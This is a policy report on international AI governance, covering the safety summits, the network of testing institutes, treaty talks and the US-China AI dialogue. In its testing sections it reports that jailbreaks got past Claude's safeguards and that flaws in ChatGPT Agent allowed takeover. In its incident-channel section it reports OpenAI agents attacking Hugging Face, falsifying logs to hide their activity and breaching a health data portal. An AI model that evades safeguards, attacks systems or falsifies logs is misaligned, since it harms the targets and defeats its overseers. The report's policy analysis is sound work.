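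For entry into force, the Paris Agreement is a better model than the test ban. It needed ratification by at least 55 parties that produced at least 55 per cent of the world's emissions, and it didn't name any of them. The United States and China together had about 38 per cent on the official list of emissions, so the other countries could in theory have brought the agreement into force without either. But both joined on the same day in September 2016, and the agreement came into force that November. A similar rule for AI could use each country's share of advanced chips instead of emissions. But if one country owned 60 per cent of the chips, a 55 per cent requirement would give it a veto even if the treaty didn't name it.

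## Multilateral AI agreements since 2023

Most AI agreements between governments since 2023 are voluntary statements. A government that dislikes one can decline to sign, and the others can publish it anyway, so a reluctant state has much less power than India had over the test ban. A reluctant state has more power over a treaty on AI and human rights and the talks on autonomous weapons, because governments have tried to write binding rules in both.

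### The four summits

Britain held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in 2023. South Korea, France and India hosted the next three.

| Summit | Who endorsed the text | Severe risk | Testing | Incident reports | Who refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | Warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Developers have a strong responsibility to test | Nothing | Nobody |
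| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Names help with chemical and biological weapons, and evasion of human oversight | Governments to work on thresholds for severe risk | Monitoring of incidents, in a separate statement by ten countries and the EU | China |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations, including China | Only recalls the earlier summits | Nothing new | Nothing | The US and Britain |
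| New Delhi, February 2026 | 91 countries and organisations, including the US and China | Only a general aim of "secure and trusted AI" | A voluntary collection of tools and benchmarks | Nothing | No leading AI power |

Early reports disagreed about the number of signatories in New Delhi. The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* quotes an official release that gives 88, despite its headline. The National's *New global AI declaration* (2026) divides the 88 into 86 countries and two international organisations, presumably the EU and a UN agricultural fund, since both are on the list. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then joined, according to Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026), so the total is 89 countries and two organisations.

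The United States and China both endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, according to the official release quoted by ThePrint. Some of the confusion about the endorsers probably arose because the declaration came out late. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that people expected it on Friday and got it late on Saturday.

Endorsing the New Delhi declaration committed Washington to very little. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* describes its principles as voluntary, and the signatories promised to respect national sovereignty. American officials also used the summit to promote their own industry. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* lists new ways to finance American AI exports, as well as a Tech Corps within the Peace Corps to help other countries use American AI.

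At the Seoul and Paris summits, the reluctant states declined to sign and the others went ahead without them. China attended the Seoul summit but did not sign the ministers' statement, and the others kept a text that was more specific than Bletchley's. In Paris, everyone signed except the United States and Britain. Vice-President JD Vance warned that too much regulation could kill the AI industry. Britain's objection was almost the opposite, that the statement did not deal properly with national security.

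Smaller groups went further than the full summits. At Bletchley, ten countries and the EU, but not China, agreed with leading companies that governments should help test new models before release. In Seoul, a similar group promised to exchange information about models and monitor incidents. The wider group of ministers there promised to propose thresholds for severe risk in time for the Paris summit, but the Paris statement contained none.

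### Did the hosts change the subject?

The texts contain less about severe risk from Paris onwards, which looks like the ceiling effect. But each host also chose the agenda. Britain called its meeting a safety summit, France an action summit and India an impact summit. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) describes the New Delhi meeting as a decisive shift from addressing hazards to spreading AI's benefits, and as India's attempt to become a counterweight to the United States and China. A text about access was also a good way to get countries without large AI companies to sign.

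The timing supports this explanation for Paris, because France had renamed the summit and chosen its themes in 2024, before President Trump returned to office. The omission of severe risk cannot have been a concession that secured American consent, because the United States did not consent. China probably wasn't the reason for the omission either, since it had already signed the warning about catastrophic harm at Bletchley, though it might have objected to something more specific.

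The New Delhi summit is harder to judge. India wanted to discuss development and the American government disliked regulation, and either would lead us to expect a text with little on severe risk. The American government had also changed since Bletchley. We can't tell whether the United States would have vetoed stronger wording, because India seems to have had little interest in proposing any.

The hosts therefore probably explain most of the change of subject, but much less of why all four texts are voluntary. Even at Bletchley, where the host wanted to discuss catastrophic risk and every government present accepted that the risk existed, nobody promised to let anyone else test a model.

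### The network of institutes

In Seoul, the ten countries and the EU also agreed to cooperate on the science of AI safety. This led in November 2024 to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, whose members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The network is the closest thing to multilateral joint evaluation so far.

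| Joint exercise | Who took part | What they tested | What they learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | The US, Britain and Singapore | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on academic knowledge, invented answers and use of several languages | Small differences in method can change the results |
| 2025 | A group led by Singapore | Two open models in ten languages, with more than 6,000 prompts | Safeguards varied between languages, and automated judges were not equally reliable in all of them |
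| 2025 | Nine members, without the US | AI agents, on leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks | Mainly how to test agents consistently |

These results are modest but useful, because two governments can't use a common test to check each other's models if a small difference in settings changes the score. The institutes found such problems by running the same tests, and would probably not have found them by discussing their work at a conference.

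The work on agents could go ahead without the United States because the members tested models that were already public, and no company's right to release a model depended on the result. Testing unreleased models would depend heavily on the United States, since many of the most capable ones belong to American companies. The American institute had its own arrangement with Britain's before the network existed.

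In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. Dropping the word "safety" may have been a concession to the United States, which had already removed it from the name of its own institute. But Britain had also replaced "safety" with "security" in its institute's name, and a new name does not by itself make the tests less demanding.

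China has never been a member of the network. In February 2025, Chinese research bodies presented the China AI Safety and Development Association as their counterpart to the foreign institutes. The network's founders were mostly American allies, so China's absence is not evidence that it refused to join. Because China has not taken part, the network's work shows what willing governments can do together but gives very little evidence of what China would accept.

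### The Council of Europe treaty

In 2024 the Council of Europe, a 46-member human rights organisation separate from the EU, completed the first binding international treaty on AI. The treaty covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, so it doesn't deal with compute or require governments to report incidents to each other. But its negotiators had to decide whether to bind private companies, as would the negotiators of any treaty on advanced AI.

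The member states had the votes, and the United States, Canada and Japan were only observers. But *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), which draws on interviews with participants, reports that the United States and the European Commission dominated the talks.

| Draft | How it dealt with private companies |
|---|---|
| June 2022, revised early 2023 | Covered them directly, like public authorities |
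| July 2023 | Removed the direct coverage |
| December 2023 | Listed three competing options |
| Final text, 2024 | Requires governments to address the risks, but lets them choose how |

Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, traces the first two steps through the published drafts. The three options in the December draft (Council of Europe, 2023) show how far apart the governments still were. Option A made no distinction between public and private AI. Under Option B, the treaty applied to public authorities, and governments were to take "appropriate steps" about companies. Option C covered both, but let governments deal with the risks from companies "progressively".

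The United States wanted the looser duty. According to Hoxtell, it said from the start that it could accept binding rules only for public bodies and for companies working on their behalf. Congress had not given the Biden administration the power to regulate private AI more widely. Canada, Japan and Britain supported the American position. The talks stalled in January 2024. Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024) reports that these four countries and Israel threatened not to sign.

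The Commission proposed that the treaty cover companies unless a government opted out. The United States wanted it to cover them only if a government opted in. Either rule would have let the United States exempt its companies, but the opt-in rule would have spared it the embarrassment of openly exempting them from a human rights treaty.

Hoxtell concludes that the American version won, but the final wording is a little stronger than this suggests. The Council of Europe's treaty says every party "shall address risks and impacts" from private AI, and must declare whether it will apply the treaty's obligations to companies or take other appropriate measures. Norway has chosen to apply the obligations. But Stoyanova finds it hard to distinguish the two options clearly, and the official explanatory report accepts voluntary measures, so a government could perhaps comply by encouraging its companies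 to adopt a code of conduct.

The reluctant states therefore won an exemption that is open to every party. This is a form of differentiated commitment, because Norway can do more than the United States under the same treaty, but the exemption still lowered the minimum the treaty requires. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) regretted that the treaty "does not cover to an equal extent public and private actors".

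The United States had no veto, and the treaty needs only five ratifications, but the Europeans gave way because they wanted the country with the most important AI companies to take part. Germany, France and several other EU members told the negotiators that broad participation mattered more than an ambitious text. They could be flexible because the EU's AI Act would bind companies in Europe whatever the treaty required. Even the stronger version would have required little change from these countries.

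The positions reversed on national security. The United States wanted the treaty to cover it, partly because China could then join only by accepting limits on its security services. EU members insisted on keeping national security out of the AI Act and gave the Commission no mandate to include it in the treaty. Washington eventually accepted an exemption. The least willing party therefore differed for each part of the treaty, and each side got the exemption it cared about most. A compute treaty could lose its substance in the same way if one government exempted military data centres and another exempted private research.

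Some of the weakening is harder to explain. The first draft set out levels of risk, with bans at the highest, and gave individuals specific rights, such as human review of an AI system's decision. The risk levels had disappeared by January 2023, although Hoxtell reports that serious negotiations began only that spring. The chair and the secretariat wrote these early drafts, perhaps after hearing objections from governments. Stoyanova warns that the official record of each state's position is confidential, so the account of who wanted what depends on interviews and leaks. Those sources agree at least about private companies.

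Despite the concessions, only the EU had ratified the treaty by September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian report. The United States, Britain, Canada and Japan have all signed but not ratified. The treaty needs four more ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, so a handful of European governments could bring it into force without the United States. Portfolio suggests that governments already gain a good reputation from signing, while ratification requires work by ministries and parliaments.

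### Autonomous weapons

The talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without direct human control, are the clearest case of the ceiling effect. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and decides by consensus.

The members held a review conference in Geneva in November 2026. Beforehand, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding treaty. About 100 countries supported binding rules, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal, and it failed.

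Instead, a group of government experts has two years to develop an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be binding, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The Red Cross called it a missed opportunity. Both descriptions are reasonable. The group's previous task was only to formulate elements of an instrument, without deciding what kind it would be. Its members may now write the instrument itself, but after more than a decade of talks they still haven't decided whether it will be binding.

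It is harder to say which state set the limit. The Greek news site InfoCom (2026) reported that diplomats blamed Russia for procedural objections that led to some formal sessions being cancelled. Even if Russia had given way, the United States or Israel could still have blocked a binding mandate. Supporters of the test ban faced the same problem.

The opponents could have blocked the two-year mandate as well. One plausible reason they didn't is that the other states can negotiate elsewhere. Governments frustrated with the same convention went outside it, where no single state had a veto, to negotiate treaties against landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. InfoCom reports that some observers and former military officials now want states to prepare for a similar process on autonomous weapons. In October 2026, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee supported a call for negotiations,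 so such a process would not lack members. If the reluctant states block talks inside the convention, the others may write a strict treaty without them, which makes a vague mandate inside the convention more attractive to them.

The earlier treaties also show the drawback of leaving. Many countries gave up the weapons, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. A treaty on autonomous weapons without these three might restrain most of the world's armies but not those that spend the most on military AI.

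### The military AI summits

Governments have also discussed military AI at separate summits, where a state that dislikes the text can decline to endorse it without blocking it. At the first, in The Hague in 2023, about 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a general call for responsible use. About the same number endorsed a "blueprint for action" in Seoul in 2024, but China did not.

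At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the declaration, and neither the United States nor China was among them. The 35 affirmed that humans remain responsible for AI-powered weapons, and supported clear chains of command, risk assessments and thorough testing. They also said that, where national security allowed, they would share information about how they oversee such weapons.

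Here the least willing states stayed out, and the text was not weakened to bring them in. The drop in signatories looks partly like a trade-off between breadth and depth, since the declaration was more concrete than the first call, though its principles were still not binding. Some delegates attributed the low number partly to tension between Washington and its European allies, so some governments may have held back because of who else was signing rather than because the text demanded too much.

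### The UN dialogue and scientific panel

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, both covering only non-military AI. Every government may take part in the dialogue, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026.

The UN Global Dialogue produced no commitments on testing, incident sharing or compute. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reports a call for an inclusive and collaborative governance system. The panel's 40 experts presented a preliminary report warning that safeguards were not keeping pace with AI's capabilities, according to EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026).

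Governments' priorities, as well as the need for universal agreement, may make it hard for the UN to agree limits on AI. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Annalena Baerbock, the president of the General Assembly, said finding agreement among 193 states was "almost impossible". The organisers of the dialogue received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning help for countries to develop and use AI. Most other groups put safety first. If this reflects what governments generally want, a majority vote at the UN might produce a text about access to AI rather than limits on it, even without the most reluctant state.

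China's response fitted these priorities. Its ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, wanted the UN to be the main channel for AI governance, with capacity-building as its focus, according to Xinhua's *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026). He also defended each country's right to choose AI products without taking sides, which would help Chinese companies sell abroad. Later that month, China promoted its plan for a World AI Cooperation Organization at a UN briefing. Representatives of more than 70 countries and organisations attended and expressed support, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa (2026), which drew on Chinese state media. Nothing China proposed would require it to show its models to foreign testers.

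In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to establish "centralized control and global governance of AI". The General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The United States has since agreed to discuss advanced AI directly with China.

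The General Assembly could vote to create the panel over the objections of the United States, the least willing state, because scientists can collect evidence and publish a report without American consent. But they would need the cooperation of American companies, and perhaps of the American government, to examine those companies' models before release.

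## Two-party AI arrangements: allies and rivals

Some government institutes already test AI models before release, with the companies' permission. In April 2024 the United States and Britain agreed to do part of this work together, and they published their first joint test of a model within eight months. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva to discuss AI risks six weeks after the US-British agreement. After two and a half years, the United States and China have a dialogue, a plan for an alert channel, and two understandings about human control of weapons, of which only one is in writing.

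### Britain and the United States

On 1 April 2024 the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, signed a memorandum of understanding between their countries' AI safety institutes. The institutes would develop common tests, share information about what models could do, explore staff exchanges and carry out at least one joint test on a publicly available model. The two governments also promised to seek similar partnerships with other countries. The memorandum took effect immediately and needed no vote in Congress or Parliament.

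It gave the institutes no power over companies. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed separately to give the American institute access to their models. That autumn the two institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1, both before release. They looked at whether the models could help with biological research, hacking and software development, and at how well Sonnet's safeguards worked.

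The tests were joint mainly in that both institutes examined the same model and published one report. Each institute largely used its own methods, and the results could differ. On the American institute's 40 public hacking exercises, o1 solved 45 per cent and the best comparison model solved 35 per cent. The British institute used 47 exercises, some of them private, and found o1 roughly level with the best comparison model. A government with only the American result would have seen a larger improvement in hacking ability than a government with only the British result.

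The institutes could not stop a release, whatever their tests found. When they found that published jailbreaks usually got past Sonnet's built-in safeguards, for example, they could only tell Anthropic and the public. The companies also tested their models themselves, so the agreement added less than the number of tests suggests. It did give the companies testers with government expertise and a second opinion they didn't control.

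### What survived the changes of name and policy

In February 2025 Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. In June the Trump administration renamed the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both continued their technical work. In September OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with another technique could take control about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The British institute found more than a dozen weaknesses in OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. These tests were arguably more useful than those of 2024, because they led the company to change its products.

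The two governments also included the institutes' partnership in a broader technology deal in September 2025. The United States suspended the deal three months later over a trade dispute, which is a reason to keep technical cooperation out of trade negotiations where possible.

CAISI's position has become both stronger and less secure. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI now let CAISI evaluate their advanced models. But in April 2026 the White House pushed out the centre's new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told the centre to stop publishing its evaluations while the government carried out a new executive order.

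Under that order, security agencies are to develop a secret test of models' hacking ability with CAISI's help. Developers may voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it. American officials may therefore see more models than before while telling other countries less about them. They could probably share the test with Britain, a close intelligence partner, but sharing it with the whole network of institutes would be much harder.

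### How much the wider network received

The network of AI safety institutes has adopted some of the two allies' methods. American and British testers worked with Singapore to run the network's first joint exercise. Britain released its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use in May 2024. Britain also led the hacking part of the network's 2025 tests of AI agents.

The most valuable part of the arrangement, access to unreleased models, did not spread. An institute can't pass on access that a company has granted to it alone, though it can give away its software. Other institutes would have to persuade the same companies to grant them access, and most have less expertise to offer in return.

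It is also unclear whether the two-party agreement led to the network. The smaller group at Bletchley had already backed government testing, and the Seoul summit, which led to the network, came only seven weeks after Raimondo and Donelan signed. But the bilateral work probably helped the network start with better methods and staff who had already used them.

### American and Chinese contacts from Geneva to Washington

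American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024 but issued no joint statement. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. The channel collapsed after the American government changed in 2025. Asia Society blames the choice of delegates, because the talks relied on general diplomats and White House staff rather than on bodies that could test advanced models and had authority over them. This explanation may overstate the importance of expertise, since a new president can ignore technical experts as easily as diplomats.

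In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the statement, which makes it firmer than anything they have agreed on AI since. It required little of the United States, which had adopted the same policy in 2022, and somewhat more of China, which had not made the promise publicly before. Neither country can inspect the other's nuclear command system to check that humans control the decision.

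There were no further formal talks on AI risks until President Trump visited Beijing on 13–15 May 2026. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that China's foreign ministry then announced an intergovernmental dialogue on AI but gave no details of its content. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors and could begin within four to eight weeks. He also doubted there would be any talks if China were ahead in AI, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*.

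The talks seem to have begun about two months later than he expected. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported on 24 September that the two countries had just held their first AI dialogue, which must mean the first since Geneva. Berkowitz reports that Bessent focused on an incident channel when he met Chinese officials the weekend before Xi's visit to Washington. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports that the American side proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security.

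Late on 25 September the White House published a fact sheet on the visit. It announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" in which the two countries would "exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI". They would hold the next exchange by November and would have a channel for incidents. Stan points out that the fact sheet did not define an incident.

### The November round

Bessent described the plans in a speech in New York on 10 November. His prepared remarks, quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), covered an expected exchange of testing practices and ways of keeping human judgment in command of the technology. Either country would also use the channel to alert the other promptly to serious incidents involving its own models, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From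 China* (2026), which summarises the text released by the Treasury. Bessent was describing his hopes, and the channel evidently did not exist yet.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and discussed AI. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed humans must be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what they would be or when the two governments would negotiate them.

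The leaders met, but it is unclear whether officials also held the promised round of the dialogue. Neither Bessent's interview nor the Chinese account of the meeting mentions an exchange of testing methods, and nobody has announced that the incident channel is working. No written statement released after the talks includes the understanding on military AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

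The scope of that understanding is unclear. Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but later in the interview he spoke only of launching a "major military operation". The broader reading would be a deep commitment for both armed forces, because a person would have to approve each target that an autonomous drone selects. Both governments could satisfy the narrower reading without changing anything, since neither is likely to let software start a war. The narrower reading is more plausible because the United States opposed negotiations in Geneva on a binding treaty about autonomous weapons in the same month. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

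### How each government describes the talks

| Meeting in 2026 | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | No official statement to match China's. Bessent spoke of "AI protocols" | A "constructive exchange" on AI, and an intergovernmental dialogue |
| Washington, September | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents" | A "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
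| Shenzhen, November | Human involvement in military decisions, and "joint guardrails" | More communication on AI safety risks, and AI always under human control |

The White House claimed that both sides had agreed to say "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. According to Reuters, Beijing said only that it valued Washington's use of the term. The Express Tribune, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that China's own statement kept the term "artificial intelligence". Xinhua's report on Bessent's New York speech, *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026), also used "artificial intelligence".

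This is mostly a matter of prestige, but it could cause a practical problem. American officials use "super intelligence" for AI in general, while many researchers use it only for systems far more capable than people. If the channel is for "SI incidents", officials on both sides need to know whether a failure of an ordinary AI model counts.

The Shenzhen accounts differ in substance too. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports Xi as saying that the two countries should ensure that AI always remains under human control. This covers civilian AI as well as weapons, but it is a general aim rather than a rule about who must approve what. In the Chinese account, Xi called for human control, whereas Bessent said both presidents had agreed to it for military AI. A Chinese official could therefore fairly easily deny that China had made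 a specific promise.

### What the incident channel still needs

The American government can alert Beijing to an AI incident only after it learns of the incident itself. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face on 11–13 July 2026, but OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. If the victim had been a Chinese ministry, the American government could not have explained the attack for a week, even with a hotline that worked perfectly.

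Domestic reporting rules would shorten only the delay after a company makes such a discovery. California's law, which took effect in January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents to a state office rather than to the federal government. China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours since November 2025, but a rule about network security may not cover a model that misbehaves inside a laboratory. Any national rule would probably have to require reports within hours, and both governments would need some way to make companies monitor their agents closely enough to notice incidents.

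The two sides also have to choose what triggers an alert. A trigger based on serious harm, such as the closure of a hospital, would produce few false alarms. But the country that suffered the harm would already know about it, so the alert could only explain the event, not warn of it. Paul Triolo, the consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested to VOA that an alert be triggered earlier, when an autonomous agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. This could give the other government time to react, but it would produce many more alerts, most of them about minor intrusions. The American proposal to report threats to national security leaves each government to judge what threatens the other, much like the convention on nuclear accidents.

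Another difficulty is that Bessent's description covers incidents involving a country's own models. Suppose a Chinese company publishes a model that anyone can download, and somebody in a third country runs it as an agent that breaks into an American port's computer systems. Beijing might not know about the incident and might reasonably deny any duty to report it. The two governments could instead base the duty on where the agent runs or who operates it, but either rule would leave out some incidents.

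Someone in each country then has to answer the call, but Asia Society describes a gap between expertise and authority in both. CAISI understands the models but can't give orders to companies or speak for the government. The National Security Agency has far more influence, but as an intelligence agency it is an awkward partner for Beijing. Bessent leads the talks with a small staff in a department that does not usually deal with AI. In China, at least eight ministries, security services and other bodies share responsibility, and none is clearly in charge of evaluating the most advanced models. Triolo thinks technical staff could work through the existing safety institutes or new regulators. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach the two leaders, so the technical staff would also need a direct route to their superiors.

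Even named contacts may stop talking when relations are bad. According to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*, the meetings under the 1998 American-Chinese agreement on safety at sea stopped in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. They resumed only in April 2024. If duty officers ran an AI channel and tested it every week, it would be harder to suspend than a series of formal meetings. But either government could refuse to answer, as China's defence minister did when the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

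The last problem is what to put in the message. A useful first alert could briefly identify the affected systems, state whether the agents were still active, and explain how to block them and whom to call. It would not need to include model weights or the security flaw that let the agents escape. But the receiving government would also want evidence that the attack was an accident. Computer logs are the obvious evidence, though they might reveal how a laboratory works and might not be reliable. VOA notes that the agents in the Hugging Face attack tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

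Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, quoted in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, also worries that a government could mistake a malfunction for an attack. She suggests joint or parallel exercises based on imagined incidents. Such exercises seem a good place to start, because both sides could test the threshold, contacts and wording for an alert without revealing a real failure.

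### Who else might join

The allied arrangement now covers more methods, but access to models has not widened. The talks between the rivals have not widened at all, and the two governments disagree about whether they should. Trump told leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had warned in September that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", Stan reports.

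Bessent is open to other countries adopting the results. In May he told CNBC that the United States would put its own best practices and values into AI and then "roll those out to the world". Under this plan, other countries would copy American rules rather than negotiate them. China is unlikely to help spread those rules. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wrote that China would not accept frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US", and that global rules must not become the business of a few technological powers. China's government prefers to work through the UN.

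The Lima statement on nuclear weapons would be the easiest part to extend to other countries. Before the Beijing summit, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University proposed bringing in Britain, France and Russia and then taking the principle to the UN. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin had an opportunity to extend it in Shenzhen, where they issued a declaration on reducing nuclear risks. The main points of the declaration listed in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) do not include human control over AI.

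Other countries have a good reason to want access to the incident channel, since victims may be outside the United States and China. Australia, for example, has said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal. The plan does not require Washington or Beijing to warn a third government. They could add this duty without admitting anyone else to their talks, and it would make the channel useful to many more countries.

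Meanwhile, American allies are cooperating more closely to protect technology. On 15 November the United States and nine partners, including Britain, Japan and India, signed a declaration on secure supply chains and sensitive technologies. Six of the ten signatories belong to the network of AI safety institutes. Beijing may find it harder to see the network as a neutral scientific body if the same governments also work together to keep technology from China.

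### Low commitments with only two parties

| Commitment | United States and Britain | United States and China |
|---|---|---|
| Joint evaluation | Tests of named models, some before release | An expected exchange of best practices |
| Incident sharing | Information about risks, with no duty to report | A planned channel, with "incident" undefined |
| Compute | None | None |
| Effect on a model's release | None | None |

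Neither the allies nor the rivals have made a binding commitment through two-party talks. The rivals have agreed to share more about incidents than the declarations from the four AI summits call for, but they have promised less testing than the network of institutes already does. Neither arrangement limits compute. Washington instead restricts China's access to chips unilaterally, and on 16 November it added restrictions on Chinese customers who rent advanced chips remotely.

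The British and American governments both wanted the tests, so a reluctant partner doesn't explain the low level of obligation. Neither government had a law that could make a company submit to the tests, so what the companies would accept probably set the limit, and in practice they accepted quite a lot.

The ceiling effect is more plausible for the United States and China. VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former White House official, suggested September's modest results might already be close to the most the relationship allows. That month, Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because the United States might lose its lead. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade scholar, told Global Times that Washington seems to want to manage risks jointly while keeping its advantage. China also has reasons to resist, including the chip restrictions and its objection to American frameworks. It is hard to say which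 country is less willing, and the answer may differ between testing and weapons.

Asia Society gives a partly different explanation: even willing leaders can't carry out an agreement if neither government has a body able to do the work. The next few months may help show whether weak institutions or unwillingness is the bigger obstacle. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December. If the main problem is weak institutions, the channel should get staff and a definition of an incident fairly soon after each government decides who is responsible for it. If the governments don't want a stronger arrangement, they could appoint an office and still leave "incident" undefined.

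## Models and arguments about future AI agreements

None of the agreements between governments described so far limits the computing power used for AI, and researchers writing in 2026 still treat such limits as proposals. The evidence on compute commitments therefore consists of models and arguments. These suggest whether Washington or Beijing is likely to be more reluctant and what might change that government's position, but they can't establish what either would accept.

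### When a leading state gains by joining

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) study a proposed kind of AI chip with a built-in security processor. The processor could prove to a foreign government how the owner had used the chip, or block forbidden uses. They model two powers that can either cooperate or race for a decisive lead in AI, to see whether governments would want an agreement that relied on such chips.

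Cooperation is worth 1 to each power, and winning the race is worth more than 1. Losing the race is worth 0, and so is a catastrophe such as a great war or a loss of control over AI. A power prefers the agreement if

(value of winning) × (chance of avoiding catastrophe) × (chance of winning) < 1

In their example, winning is worth 1.5 and a race has a 10 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. If the two powers are evenly matched, racing is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 0.68, to each, so both join. If one of them has an 80 per cent chance of winning, racing is worth 1.08 to it, so it stays out. The laggard would get only 0.27 from racing, so it could still gain from an agreement after making a concession, such as accepting a smaller share of the permitted computing power. The leader joins once the concession makes the agreement worth more than 1.08 to it.

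The answer depends heavily on the assumed numbers. If winning is worth 2, the agreement has to be worth more than 1.44 to the leader. If winning is worth 1.5 but the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent, racing is worth 0.96 and the leader joins without a concession. Aarne and Petrie base their 10 per cent chance of catastrophe partly on a 2023 survey of machine-learning researchers, in which the median respondent gave at least a 5 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They also accept that states would probably rather lose to a rival than to an AI system, which makes racing more attractive than the model implies and the necessary concession larger.

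The same formula applies after both powers have joined. With the original numbers, secretly breaking the agreement is worthwhile for a power only if it expects this to raise its chance of winning above 74 per cent. Quick detection would keep that chance closer to 50 per cent.

### Is the leader or the laggard more reluctant?

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all economically important work. Each of two states either races to build it or pauses to make development as safe as possible. Racing improves a state's chance of building superintelligence first, but if a state that races wins, there is a 15 per cent chance of a catastrophe that harms both states. They measure this harm as a multiple of the value of winning safely.

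The table applies their formulas to the case where the loser gets nothing and there is little doubt that superintelligence can be built. The leader in the right-hand column has an 88 per cent chance of winning if both states make the same choice.

| Result | Cost of catastrophe, evenly matched states | Cost of catastrophe, clear leader |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | Below 1.6 | Below 1.4 |
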